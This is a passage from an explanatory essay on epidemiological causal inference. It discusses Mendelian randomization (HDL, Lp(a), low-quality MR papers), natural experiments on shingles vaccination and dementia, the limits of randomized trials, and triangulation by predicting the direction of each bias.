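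Drugs, like variants, can have bypass effects. *Atherosclerosis Residual Lipid Risk* describes torcetrapib, a CETP inhibitor that raised HDL and lowered LDL but increased cardiovascular events by 25%, apparently in part because it also raised blood pressure. That trial could not have shown whether HDL protects the heart. But niacin, fibrates and the LIPG variant raise HDL by different routes, and it would be odd if each had a side effect just large enough to cancel a large benefit. A protective effect as large as the one in the cohorts is therefore very unlikely. A small effect is still possible, and HDL particles may have some protective property that is not captured by measuring their cholesterol.

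### Lipoprotein(a) and the 2026 trial

Genetic studies and trials agreed about HDL but not about lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), an LDL-like particle whose level in the blood is largely inherited. In Voight's data, each copy of one variant that raises Lp(a) was associated with a 72% higher risk of heart attack. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first outcomes trial of a drug aimed at Lp(a), pelacarsen, in 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a). The drug did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent coronary procedures.

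The drug lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But CP24's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) reports that it made essentially no difference when researchers looked separately at patients with conditions such as diabetes or at particular kinds of cardiovascular event.

Pleiotropy is a less natural explanation here than it was for HDL, because the LPA gene encodes the protein that distinguishes Lp(a) from LDL. The drug may have had a harmful effect that cancelled the benefit. Or gene–environment equivalence may have failed, since the variants act from birth and the patients already had diseased arteries. That is plausible, but some people had expected the trial to work, and a similar after-the-fact appeal to duration did poorly for blood pressure. A trial in younger people without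 heart disease would test this explanation. For now, the genetic evidence supports a claim about lifelong exposure, and the trial counts heavily against treating patients like these with pelacarsen.

### Mass-produced studies

Two-sample studies used to take a lot of work, but an analyst can now choose an exposure and an outcome on a website and get a result in minutes. Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden (2025), in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One*, found that the number of Mendelian randomization papers had almost doubled each year since 2022, to just over 6,500 in 2024. PLOS One alone received nearly 1,800 such submissions that year.

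*The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* (Hemani, Stender and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about a hundred of the most recent papers and judged the large majority to be of low quality. Many tested pairs of variables with no good reason to expect a link. Paper mills, companies that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, have adopted the free software used for these analyses. Annual users of one popular platform rose from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025, and searches per user also rose steeply. Hemani and colleagues suspect that some users try many combinations of variables and report those that reach statistical significance.

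A standard analysis can reproduce a result that better evidence contradicts. *Lipid Metabolism Traits Mediate the Effect of Psoriasis on Myocardial Infarction Risk*, published in 2023, reports an inverse-variance odds ratio of 0.785 (0.726 to 0.848) for HDL and heart attacks. This estimate is almost identical to the one Bowden and colleagues had shown to be suspect seven years earlier, but its interval is narrower.

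Routine use of Mendelian randomization can fail badly, as studies of COVID-19 show. *Challenges in interpreting Mendelian randomization studies with a disease as the exposure* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 two-sample studies that used variants linked to COVID-19 to look for its effects on other conditions, from heart disease to cancer. In 45 of them, the outcome data had been published before 2019, and the rest probably also used data from before the pandemic. The people in those datasets had never had COVID-19, so it could not have caused their outcomes. Yet 35 of the 57 studies found an association, and the results of 45 were interpreted as evidence about whether COVID-19 has such effects.

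The mistake was in the ratio's γ, which the researchers took from people exposed to the virus, in whom the variants predicted COVID-19 well. Fifty-four of the studies chose their variants by this kind of statistical test. In the outcome data the true γ was zero, so the relevance condition failed and any real association between the variants and the outcome had to arise by another route. For example, some of the variants are related to lung disease, immunity and inflammation. The review works as a large accidental negative control, showing that a study can have a strong instrument and a significant result even when the effect is impossible. It doesn't give an error rate for the method in general, because many of the studies tested several outcomes and journals may have favoured positive results.

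More careful studies have also been flawed. One group tested whether vitamin D reduces mortality only in people who have too little of it, by estimating the genetic effect separately at different vitamin D levels. Those levels depend partly on the genetic variants, so sorting people by them would create selection bias. To avoid this, the group used a non-linear method that subtracts the genetic contribution before sorting, which assumes that the variants raise vitamin D by the same amount in everyone. The amount actually varies between people, so the sorting still introduced bias. The group had to withdraw the paper, and when they redid the analysis with a method that relaxes the assumption, the apparent benefit largely disappeared. Hemani and colleagues note that non-linear studies had appeared in high-status journals and influenced clinical guidelines before other researchers found the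 flaws.

Several journals published stricter rules in 2025. Williams, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations for papers performing Mendelian randomization analyses*, write that *PLOS Genetics* almost always rejects papers that only run standard software on public data. The journal expects tests for pleiotropy, attention to ancestry and other kinds of supporting evidence. The *European Journal of Epidemiology* will not review a paper without a completed reporting checklist. *PLOS One* requires a checklist, a justification for the question and confirmation in a second dataset.

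Confirmation in a second dataset is only replication, though, since a variant with a bypass effect will have the same bypass effect there.

### Counting a genetic study as one approach

Before considering a genetic study's result alongside a cohort and a trial, a reader has to check what the variants do, whether they could affect the outcome other than through the exposure, and whether that would exaggerate the effect or hide it. The reader also has to check that the people in the outcome data actually had the exposure and that it varied among them. A study's use of Mendelian randomization doesn't establish any of this. Ten papers that apply the same variants to the same public data count as one piece of evidence. Agreement between the weighted median and MR-Egger is stronger evidence than agreement between two ways of adjusting a cohort, because the two methods make different assumptions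 about pleiotropy, but a shared confounder can bias both.

Null results often deserve more trust than positive ones. Burgess and colleagues argue that when an analysis includes many possibly pleiotropic variants and still shows no association, the exposure probably has no effect on the outcome, because bias is more likely to create an association than to cancel one. This holds only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude an effect that matters. In two-sample analyses, however, weak instruments do bias estimates toward the null.

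Hemani and colleagues also warn about a newer kind of paper that pairs a cohort-style analysis of NHANES, an American health survey, with a two-sample genetic analysis of the same question and calls the combination triangulation. The two analyses can agree because researchers selected the questions on which they matched. In the British women's cohort, 45% of pairs of characteristics were correlated. At that rate, someone who searched 1,000 pairs with no causal link would find an association in the survey for about 450. Even an unbiased genetic test would find an effect in about 22 of those by chance, and in about 11 it would point the same way as the survey. Each of those 11 could be published as agreement between two approaches with different biases. A reader who saw only those papers would need to know how many pairs the researchers had tried.

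## Natural experiments and randomized trials

Like genes, policies and outside events can divide people by exposure without regard to their health. A government may offer a vaccine only to people born after a certain date, a law may apply on only one side of a border, or a food shortage may affect one region but not the next. Epidemiologists call such an event a natural experiment. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the exposure themselves, at random.

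The event has to be unrelated to the other causes of the disease. A birth date is close to ideal, but doctors' habits are more doubtful. Hammerton and Munafò mention studies that compared patients whose doctors preferred different drugs for quitting smoking. Doctors who favour a newer drug may also work in richer areas. Lawlor and colleagues consider non-genetic instruments like this one more likely to be associated with confounders than genetic variants or random assignment are.

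### Vaccinated people are healthier to begin with

Shingles is a painful rash that appears when the chickenpox virus, dormant in nerve cells since childhood, becomes active again. Some researchers suspect that these reactivations also contribute to dementia, in which case a shingles vaccine might help prevent it.

The cohort study *Recombinant zoster vaccine is associated with a reduced risk of dementia* (2026) compared 65,800 members of a Californian health plan who had received this shingles vaccine with 263,200 who had not. The adjusted hazard ratio for dementia was 0.49 (0.46 to 0.51). But people who get vaccinated tend to be healthier and better off, so the study also compared the vaccinated members with people who had received Tdap, a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough. The hazard ratio was then 0.73 (0.67 to 0.79), which means that more than half of the original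 association (on the log scale) disappeared when both groups had chosen to get a vaccine. The rest could be a real effect, or people who seek out a shingles vaccine may differ from people who get a tetanus booster.

### Regression discontinuity and the Welsh birthdays

In September 2013 Wales began offering Zostavax, a shingles vaccine made from live, weakened virus. People born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for it for at least a year. Anyone born earlier had already turned 80 and never became eligible. In *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025) used health records to compare people born on either side of that date.

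The obvious comparison is between people born in the last week before the cut-off and people born in the first week after it. But the records include only about 320 people for each week of birth, and with so few, chance alone could shift the difference in dementia risk by five or six percentage points. Regression discontinuity uses a wider range of birth dates but still makes the comparison at the cut-off:

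1. Plot the share of people who later get a dementia diagnosis against their week of birth.
2. Choose a window around the cut-off. Fit one line to the people born before it and another to those born after, giving the most weight to those born closest to it.
3. Extend both lines to the cut-off. The gap between them there is the effect of being eligible.
4. Measure the gap in vaccination in the same way, and divide the first gap by the second to get the effect of vaccination.

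The last step is the same ratio that Mendelian randomization uses, with a birthday in place of a gene.

The method assumes that every other influence on dementia changes smoothly with date of birth, as age does. It fails if another programme uses the same cut-off, or if people can move to the favourable side, as they can with an income limit but not with a date of birth. It can also fail when the true relationship is curved, because straight lines fitted on either side of the cut-off may show a jump that doesn't exist.

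In Wales, the share of people who had ever received the vaccine jumped from 0.01% to 47.2% at the cut-off. Over seven years, eligibility lowered the chance of a new dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points (0.2 to 2.7). For people who took the vaccine, the estimated reduction was 3.5 points (0.6 to 7.1), about a fifth of their risk. Dividing the 1.3-point reduction by the jump in uptake (0.472) gives only 2.8 points. The published estimate is probably higher because it uses a narrower window, 91 weeks on either side of the cut-off instead of 134, so the result depends somewhat on the analysts' choices.

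Eyting and colleagues ran unusually thorough checks. As a positive control, they estimated the vaccine's effect on shingles and found a reduction of 2.3 percentage points (0.5 to 3.9), similar in relative terms to what trials had shown. They found no jump at the cut-off in education, earlier illnesses, or the use of flu vaccines and statins. If a broader health programme had used the same date, eligibility should also have affected new diagnoses of other common diseases, but they found no such general effect. When they moved the cut-off to 2 September in other years, the effect on dementia disappeared.

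### Difference-in-differences

A second method compares changes over time. Suppose that new dementia diagnoses in a province rise from 10 to 11 per 1,000 people a year after it introduces a vaccine, while in a province without the vaccine they rise from 9 to 12. The first province's rate went up by 1 and the second's by 3, so the estimated effect is 1 − 3, or −2 per 1,000. In general:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the unexposed group)

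Permanent differences between the two provinces, such as in wealth or in how readily doctors diagnose dementia, cancel out. The method assumes that without the vaccine the rates in both provinces would have changed by the same amount. This assumption typically fails because something else changed in only one province, such as new memory clinics opening, or because the rates were already drifting apart. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the programme, but they can't observe how the trends would have continued without the vaccine.

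Eyting's team used a version of this on the Welsh data. In every birth year, people born in early September may have been among the oldest in their school class and those born in late August among the youngest, which could affect their health in later life. The team therefore subtracted any jump at 2 September in earlier birth years from the jump in 1933, and estimated that vaccination led to a reduction of 3.1 points (0.4 to 5.8). This makes it less likely that a general effect of early September birthdays explains the original result. But both analyses use the same patients and diagnoses, so their agreement is little evidence against errors in the records.

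### Australia and Canada

Australia started a free Zostavax programme in November 2016 for people aged 70 to 79, so eligibility again changed at the eightieth birthday. *Effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia occurrence* (Pomirchy, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from 65 general practices there. In Ontario, the cut-offs were birth dates at the start of 1945 and of 1946, so the people affected were only about 70. *Herpes zoster vaccination and incident dementia in Canada* (Pomirchy, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found a reduction of 2.0 percentage points in new dementia diagnoses at each cut-off. It also used difference-in-differences, which doesn't depend on what happens at a particular birthday, and found that diagnoses became less common in Ontario's eligible birth cohorts than in the same cohorts in provinces without a programme.

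The table gives the regression discontinuity results in percentage points. The last column is the effect of eligibility divided by the jump in uptake. The Ontario uptake figure is from Practical Reviews' *HZ Vaccination Associated With Reduced Risk of Dementia Diagnosis*.

| | Jump in uptake | Fall in dementia diagnoses from eligibility | Follow-up | Implied fall from vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
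| Wales | 47.2 | 1.3 (0.2 to 2.7) | 7 years | 2.8 |
| Australia | 16.4 | 1.8 (0.4 to 3.3) | 7.4 years | 11.0 |
| Ontario (1946 cut-off) | 27.4 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.5) | 5.5 years | 7.3 |

The three studies agree on the direction of the effect but much less on its size. In Wales, people around the cut-off had roughly a 15 to 18% chance of a dementia diagnosis over seven years. If the risk was similar in Australia, the vaccine would have to prevent well over half of cases to produce the result found there.

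The Ontario figure is even harder to believe. The risk of dementia roughly doubles with every five years of age, so people ten years younger than the Welsh should have about a quarter of the risk, or around 4%. Eligibility led about another 27% of people to get vaccinated, so even if the vaccine prevented every case among them, the overall risk would fall by only about one percentage point, not two. Unless Ontario's doctors recorded far more dementia than that, chance or bias must have inflated the estimate. The lower ends of the Australian and Ontario intervals are compatible with an effect of the Welsh size, so the three results are consistent, but they are weaker confirmation than three significant results might suggest.

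### The English result

In June 2026 George Davey Smith presented an analysis of 6.3 million people in England, which had used the same vaccine and eligibility cut-off as Wales. Munro, in *The truth about the shingles vaccine and dementia*, reports that eligibility clearly reduced recorded shingles but had no effect on dementia. According to Prasad, in *The Shingles vaccine DOES NOT reduce dementia in England*, the team still found no effect when they ignored the first 12 months and used a narrower window. The team also tried to make the Welsh result disappear by varying the analysis, but could change only its size and not its direction.

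One possible explanation is that England's dementia data came from hospital records, which miss many cases. If they missed half, the Welsh effect of 1.3 points would appear as about 0.65. But the English sample was about 22 times as large, so its random error should be less than a quarter of the Welsh error, or roughly 0.3 points either way. An effect of 0.65 should therefore be detectable. The English records seem to miss many shingles cases, since they showed a reduction in shingles of 0.12 points, compared with 1.0 in Wales. A real effect on dementia could go unnoticed if the records missed dementia equally badly, but that seems unlikely because people with dementia end up in hospital much more often than people with shingles. Munro adds that the Welsh result holds when researchers use only hospital data.

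Death certificates are harder to reconcile with the English result. *The effect of herpes zoster vaccination on the occurrence of deaths* (Michalik, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the same birthday cut-off to deaths in England and Wales. Eyting and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, summarise the result as eligibility averting about 1 in 20 dementia deaths over nine years. England has about 95% of the combined population, so two analyses of nearly the same people disagree, and nobody has yet explained why. A reduction of a fifth from vaccination now looks doubtful, though a smaller effect is still possible.

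### What these natural experiments have in common

The positive studies from Wales, Australia and Canada all came from one research group, led by Pascal Geldsetzer at Stanford. They could still be right, but the group made similar analytical choices each time, and Munro notes that regression discontinuity leaves analysts a lot of freedom. The same group has since reported fewer diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, and fewer deaths from dementia among people who already had it, in *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease*. These results rely on the same Welsh cut-off, so any flaw in the first Welsh study could affect them too.

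All the studies also depend on doctors to notice and record dementia. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that people who seek care for some other condition are more likely to have a dementia assessment. A vaccine that prevents shingles also prevents doctor visits for shingles, so it could reduce dementia diagnoses without reducing dementia, and this could happen in every country studied.

In Wales, at least, this bias can't explain the whole effect. For every 100 people vaccinated, the vaccine prevented about 2.3 shingles diagnoses and 3.5 dementia diagnoses. Even if every one of those shingles cases would have led a doctor to discover dementia, a third of the effect on dementia would remain. The estimate was also similar among the 88% of patients who had seen their doctor at least once a year before the programme began. Simply missing some dementia cases on both sides of the cut-off would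 make the absolute effect look smaller.

These numbers also count against the simplest biological explanation, that the vaccine works only by preventing attacks of shingles. If it prevented more dementia than shingles, it would also have to suppress reactivations that never cause a rash, or strengthen the immune system more generally. Eyting and colleagues find both plausible. They suggest that a general immune effect might explain why the benefit in Wales was mainly in women, since live vaccines often have stronger side benefits in women. However, the Australian study found no clear difference between the sexes.

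### What randomization removes

Shingrix, a newer vaccine that contains a viral protein and no live virus, has largely replaced Zostavax. In *The recombinant shingles vaccine is associated with lower risk of dementia*, Taquet, Dercon and colleagues (2024) used the rapid switch between the two in the United States as a natural experiment. Everyone they compared had chosen to get vaccinated, which removes much of the healthy-vaccinee bias but doesn't account for other changes around the time of the switch. HDR UK's *First-of-its-kind study evaluates link between shingles vaccine and reduced risk of dementia* describes another natural experiment. From September 2023, people in the UK became eligible for Shingrix as they turned 65, while those already 66 had to wait until 70.

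Two randomized trials of Shingrix also began in 2026. *A Study to Evaluate the Effect of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*, from Shingrix's maker, GSK, describes a Finnish trial that will assign 33,609 people aged 76 or over to the vaccine or a placebo in a 3:1 ratio. GSK expects the main results in 2030. The Danish trial in *Recombinant Herpes Zoster Vaccine for Prevention of Cardiovascular Events and Dementia* (2026) will assign about 162,000 people aged 65 or over to Shingrix or no vaccine.

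Random assignment removes confounding at the start of a trial, even by factors that researchers haven't identified or measured. Healthier people are as likely to end up in one group as the other, so any initial differences between the groups are due to chance. Random assignment also rules out reverse causation. In a trial testing whether a vaccine reduces the risk of dementia, for example, early dementia can't affect who is assigned to get the vaccine.

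Randomization can't prevent problems that arise after assignment, such as dropout. Suppose 1,000 people get a useless vaccine and 1,000 get a placebo, and 100 in each group will develop dementia. Suppose also that people in early decline tolerate side effects badly, so 30 of the 100 leave the vaccine group before diagnosis, while only 10 leave the placebo group. Among those who stay, 70 of 970 people in the vaccine group and 90 of 990 in the placebo group develop dementia. The relative risk is 0.79, so the useless vaccine appears to prevent a fifth of cases. The Finnish and Danish trials reduce this risk by taking diagnoses from national health records, so they can keep following people who stop attending.

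That choice brings back the problem of recorded diagnoses. In Denmark, people will know whether they have had the vaccine, which may affect how they and their doctors respond to memory problems. The Finnish trial uses a placebo, which prevents this. But even with randomization and a placebo, vaccinated people will get less shingles and may therefore see doctors less often. A trial that tested everyone's memory on a fixed schedule would avoid this bias but would cost much more.

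Skipping injections will also dilute the measured effect, as stopping the tablets did in the hormone therapy trial. Comparing people by what they actually took would reintroduce confounding, because those who skip injections may be less healthy.

Trials may also be too short or recruit unrepresentative participants. Dementia develops over many years, and Munro describes the Danish trial as lasting three, so the trial could miss a slow effect. Volunteers are often healthier than other people of their age, and researchers may exclude anyone likely to suffer side effects or stop treatment. Natural experiments can include people who would never volunteer for a trial, but the Welsh estimate still applies mainly to people aged 79 or 80 who accept a vaccine when offered one.

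Neither trial will show whether the live vaccine works against dementia. Geldsetzer told Cardiff University that his team hoped to raise money from philanthropists for a trial of it (*Shingles vaccine may help prevent and slow dementia, study finds*). Munro doubts that researchers could ethically leave a control group unprotected against shingles where Shingrix is available. If they gave the control group Shingrix and both vaccines prevented dementia, the trial would show no difference.

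### Using a trial to study what the treatment changes

A trial can also provide evidence about something its treatment alters. Suppose a drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg and people assigned to it have 0.82 times the risk of coronary disease. If the drug affects the heart only through blood pressure, random assignment is an instrument for blood pressure, and the calculation for 10 mmHg is:

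ln(0.82) × 10/8 = −0.25

That is a relative risk of 0.78. As in Mendelian randomization, the estimate would be biased if the drug also affected the outcome other than by lowering blood pressure, for instance by thinning the blood. To check for this, Lawlor and colleagues recommend comparing drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways. If each drug gives a similar estimate per mmHg, a side effect of one drug is less likely to explain the result.

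A trial of a blood pressure drug and a genetic study of blood pressure can share a bias. The drug may block the same protein that a genetic variant disables. If losing that protein's function harms the heart by some route other than blood pressure, both studies will wrongly attribute the harm to blood pressure. Agreement between the studies is stronger evidence when the drug and the variant act through different proteins.

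### Whether trials should rank above other designs

Prasad argues that only the two randomized trials can give a definitive answer on shingles vaccination and dementia. Lawlor and colleagues agree that well-conducted trials are the best evidence on whether a treatment works, but they would use other approaches to study exposures that nobody can randomize and to decide which treatments justify an expensive trial. Hammerton and Munafò argue that no single study or method, however good, can settle a causal question.

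Gutierrez and colleagues treat randomization as the ideal instrument and judge a natural experiment partly by how far it departs from that ideal. This ranks a perfect trial highest, but they point out that it would need full adherence, perfect blinding and no uneven dropout, and would have to cover every kind of person and every relevant dose. No real trial meets all these conditions, so they count trials as one source of evidence among several.

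The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because evidence can be ranked only for a particular question. A large, blinded trial with few dropouts should outweigh any number of cohort studies on whether a vaccine prevents dementia in people like the trial's participants during the years the trial runs. The vitamin E trials deserved that much weight. A trial of Shingrix in Finland is a much weaker reason to reject the result of a natural experiment on Zostavax in Wales, because the two vaccines could have different effects.

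Ranking studies by design also doesn't help when two studies of the same design disagree. The Welsh and English studies have the same cut-off, vaccine and method, so any hierarchy would rank them equally, with only size to separate them. The larger English sample makes chance a less likely explanation for the English result, but it can't correct for cases missing from hospital records. A more useful next step would be to link English hospital records, general practice records and death certificates for the same people, and check which of these sources the effect appears in.

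## Predicting the direction of each bias and reading the results

Missed diagnoses could hide a real benefit of the shingles vaccine against dementia, but if they were equally common on both sides of the birthday cut-off, they couldn't make an ineffective vaccine look protective. Working this out before seeing the result makes it much easier to interpret. Researchers who triangulate try to predict the direction of bias in every approach, then compare the results with those predictions and with each other.

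### What to write down beforehand

For each approach, researchers write down the bias most likely to distort the result, which way it would push the estimate, and why. Lawlor and colleagues point out that the direction depends on the causal question, so researchers can't look it up in a general list of study designs. For example, confounding by wealth inflates the estimated benefit of breastfeeding in Britain, where richer mothers breastfeed more, and reduces it in places where they breastfeed less.

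The reason for predicting a bias's direction matters because other people can check it. For example, anyone with data on income can test the two claims in "Richer mothers breastfeed more, and their children are thinner for other reasons", whereas "Confounding, exaggerates the benefit" is hard to dispute because it gives no reason.

One of Lawlor and colleagues' examples is a case-control study of bowel cancer with two control groups, healthy people and people with other cancers. Patients tend to over-report anything they suspect of causing their illness, so comparing them with healthy people will usually exaggerate an effect. People with other cancers probably remember the past much as the bowel cancer patients do. But if the exposure causes those cancers too, it will be common among these controls, and its effect on bowel cancer will look too small.

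### Estimates that bracket the truth

Suppose the odds ratio is 1.5 with healthy controls and 1.2 with cancer controls. If the first can only be too high and the second only too low, the true value lies between them. On the logarithmic scale:

higher estimate = true effect + a

lower estimate = true effect − b

Here a and b are the sizes of the two biases, and neither is negative. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a + b, so the gap between the estimates is the sum of the two biases. Close agreement therefore means that both biases are small. Since 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25, neither estimate can be wrong by more than 25%. If the estimates were 1.32 and 1.28, neither could be wrong by more than about 3%.

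Now suppose both estimates can only be too high. The gap between them is a − b, which is small whenever the biases are similar in size, even if both are large. Estimates of 1.32 and 1.28 would be compatible with a true value of 1.25 or with no effect, though they would still set an upper limit of 1.28 on the true value. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that triangulation may not increase confidence in the result when all the biases run in the same direction and are similar in size.

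The reasoning above ignores random error. If the 95% intervals were 1.05 to 1.37 for the lower estimate and 1.30 to 1.73 for the higher one, a cautious reader would place the true value between 1.05 and 1.73.

When the estimate predicted to be too low comes out clearly higher than the one predicted to be too high, at least one prediction was wrong or the studies answered different questions. Something similar happened with blood pressure, where the cohorts and trials were expected to exaggerate the effect but gave smaller estimates than the genetic study.

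A bias toward the null makes a positive finding more convincing. If half the variation in a recorded exposure is random error, a true relative risk of 1.44 will appear as 1.2, but a true relative risk of 1 will still appear as 1. The measurement error therefore can't explain an observed 1.2, and the real effect is probably larger. But this reasoning needs a precise estimate, because chance could easily produce 1.2 in a small study, and researchers are more likely to publish a result that chance has inflated.

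A downward bias can move an estimate away from the null as well as toward it. For example, a bias that lowers every relative risk by a fifth turns 1.0 into 0.8, making an exposure with no effect look beneficial. If a study open to that bias finds harm, that is strong evidence of harm, but the bias may fully explain a finding of benefit.

### Breastfeeding and later body mass

*The metabolic conditioning of obesity* cites a systematic review by Horta and colleagues in which overweight and obesity were 26% less common at ages 1 to 9 among people who had been breastfed, and 37% less common at ages 10 to 19. Lawlor and colleagues used five approaches to examine whether breastfeeding caused this difference. Most of their results concern body mass index (BMI), weight divided by height squared.

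| Approach | Key bias | Predicted direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts | Confounding by the mother's social position and BMI | Exaggerates the benefit | Lower BMI in breastfed children, less so after adjustment |
| Britain compared with five low- and middle-income countries | Confounding by social position | If this explains the British result, no association or the opposite one elsewhere | Longer breastfeeding went with lower BMI in Britain but not elsewhere |
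| Siblings | Mothers recalled breastfeeding years later | Toward the null | Too imprecise to interpret |
| Belarus trial | Mothers may have adopted other healthy habits | Exaggerates the benefit | No effect on BMI at 6.5 or 11.5 years |
| Negative controls (pigeons and mice in the home) | The same confounding as for obesity | If confounding explains the obesity result, fewer pigeons and more mice in breastfed children's homes | Fewer pigeons and more mice |

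The trial assigned maternity hospitals in Belarus either to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to their usual practice. *Prospective associations of parental smoking, alcohol use, marital status, maternal satisfaction*, a later study of the same children, reports that 43.3% of babies in the programme were exclusively breastfed at three months, compared with 6.4% of the others. Lawlor and colleagues expected any bias to make breastfeeding look better than it was, because mothers in the programme might also have given their children a healthier diet or encouraged them to be more active. The null result is persuasive because that bias couldn't have hidden a real benefit.

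Their table leaves out a bias in the other direction. More than half the mothers in the programme were not breastfeeding exclusively at three months, which diluted any effect. If exclusive breastfeeding for three months made overweight 37% less common in adolescence, the programme should have made it roughly 14% less common, because (1 − 0.37 × 0.433) / (1 − 0.37 × 0.064) is 0.86. But at age 16 the odds of overweight or obesity were 1.14 times as high in the programme group, according to a summary by MDedge. Dilution can't turn a benefit into higher odds, so a benefit as large as the cohorts suggested is unlikely.

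The trial has a more serious limitation. *Causal effects of breastfeeding promotion on child health* reports that it was designed for mothers who already intended to breastfeed. It therefore compared more breastfeeding with less, while many of the cohorts compared breastfed children with children who were never breastfed.

The international comparison addresses confounding directly, since in the five poorer countries social position was either unrelated to breastfeeding or related to it in the opposite direction. But Horta's larger review found a similar association in richer and poorer countries. This makes the result from those five countries less secure, but it doesn't refute the comparison, because a country's income doesn't show which of its mothers breastfeed.

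The data on pigeons and mice come from a cohort in the west of England. Breastfeeding can't plausibly affect whether pigeons or mice get into a house, so any association must come from confounding or some other bias. Lawlor and colleagues first checked how the measured confounders related to each pest, and predicted that breastfeeding would be associated with the two in opposite directions. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at seven. Their parents were less likely to report pigeons, by about the same proportion, and more likely to report mice. The association with mice was the strongest of the three.

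Predicting both directions correctly is impressive, because if some parents simply tended to report more problems, the associations with both pests would have shifted in the same direction. But it doesn't prove that confounding explains the whole association with obesity. Social position may affect pigeons more or less than it affects children's weight, so the matching sizes of the associations could be a coincidence.

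Lawlor and colleagues conclude that every approach except the sibling studies points to no meaningful effect of breastfeeding on BMI. That seems right for longer or more exclusive breastfeeding. The evidence is weaker for any breastfeeding compared with none, because the trial did not test that comparison.

### Alcohol and dementia

*The relationship between alcohol use and dementia in adults* pools 15 cohorts of people over 60. Compared with abstainers, light-to-moderate drinkers had a hazard ratio for dementia of 0.78 (0.70 to 0.87), and moderate-to-heavy drinkers had one of 0.62 (0.51 to 0.77). Gutierrez and colleagues compare such results with twin and genetic studies. In *Alcohol Use and Risk of Dementia in Diverse Populations*, Topiwala, Levey and colleagues (2026) have since published a cohort analysis of 559,559 people in Britain and the United States and a genetic analysis using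 data from 2.4 million people.

| Approach | Key bias | Predicted direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cohorts | Residual confounding; deaths before dementia can develop | Exaggerates protection | Lowest risk at 12.5 g of alcohol a day or less |
| Twins | Errors in recording drinking and dementia | Toward the null | No significant association in Sweden; lowest risk at up to 5 g a day in Finland |
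| Earlier genetic studies | Pleiotropy; survival | Not stated | Risk rose with drinking in one; no change in risk but earlier onset in the other |
| Topiwala's cohorts | Early dementia reduces drinking; residual confounding | Exaggerates protection | Lower risk in light drinkers than in non-drinkers or heavy drinkers |
| Topiwala's genetic analysis | Pleiotropy; survival | Unknown overall | Odds ratio 1.15 (1.03 to 1.27) for roughly tripling weekly drinks |

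(A standard American drink contains about 14 g of alcohol.)

One popular explanation for the apparent protection is that abstainers include people who gave up drinking because they were ill. If so, former drinkers should be less healthy than people who never drank. In the 15 pooled cohorts, the two groups had almost the same risk of dementia, with a hazard ratio of 0.98 (0.81 to 1.18). Topiwala and colleagues also found a higher risk in both former drinkers and people who had never drunk. Former drinkers therefore don't seem to be the main reason for the apparent protection.

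Reverse causation among current drinkers has better support. Many of the military veterans in the American cohort had reported their drinking several times. Consumption fell with age in all drinkers, but it fell faster in those who later developed dementia. If this faster decline explains the apparent protection, drinking should look more protective when researchers measure it closer to the diagnosis.

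Topiwala and colleagues found that the estimates moved in the predicted direction. When they used answers from about four years before diagnosis, people having 7 to 14 drinks a week had a hazard ratio of 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) compared with lighter drinkers, and heavy drinking looked less harmful than it did in answers from about nine years before diagnosis. This is a good way to test a predicted direction because it varies the amount of bias. The earlier and later answers came from different questionnaires, though, which could explain part of the change.

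The twin studies are harder to interpret than the table implies, because comparing twins does not remove reverse causation. Early dementia can reduce one twin's drinking without affecting the other's. If the studies' only bias were toward the null, the Finnish result would be fairly good evidence that light drinking protects the brain. The studies also include few twins who differ in their drinking, so chance could easily have affected the results.

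In the genetic analysis, survival bias should hide harm, so a finding of harm is stronger evidence than it would be without that bias. Pleiotropy could instead exaggerate harm, since variants that increase drinking may also affect smoking or mental health. The association between alcohol use disorder and dementia persisted when Topiwala and colleagues accounted for smoking or cannabis use, but weakened when they accounted for post-traumatic stress disorder.

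The net direction of these biases is unknown, so the true effect may not lie between the cohort and genetic estimates. The cohorts rule out only a benefit larger than the one they found. The evidence against the benefit they found comes from the veterans' changing habits and from the genetic analysis, which points to harm.

Topiwala and colleagues go further and suggest that any amount of alcohol may contribute to dementia. They divided participants into five groups by drinking level and found no sign that light drinking was protective. This kind of non-linear analysis had given misleading results for vitamin D, so they checked it with age and sex as negative controls and found no problem. But they acknowledge that their estimates are less precise at low doses. The data don't support drinking to protect the brain, though the study could have missed a very small effect of light drinking in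 either direction. A 2026 review, *Prevention of cognitive decline and dementia*, still describes the evidence as mixed.

### Maternal glucose and birthweight

A mother's blood glucose in pregnancy affects her baby's weight, but the estimated size of the effect differs between approaches. This table shows the results for each additional 1 mmol/L of fasting glucose.

| Approach | Key bias | Predicted direction | Result |
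|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts, adjusted for the mother's BMI, age, social position and previous births | Confounding that remains after adjustment | Exaggerates | About 115 g heavier |
| White British compared with Pakistani-origin mothers | Confounding by social position | If present, a weaker association in Pakistani-origin mothers | Weaker, with a smaller gap after adjustment |
| Genetic study | Adjustment for the child's own variants | Slightly toward the null | More than 300 g heavier |
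| Trial of treatment for mild gestational diabetes | No glucose monitoring in the control group | Exaggerates | More than 300 g heavier |

Researchers in the genetic study adjusted for the child's variants because these affect growth directly, but this adjustment can bias the result by linking the mother's genes to the father's. A child inherits variants from both parents, so among children with the same number of glucose-raising variants, those whose mothers carry more tend to have fathers who carry fewer.

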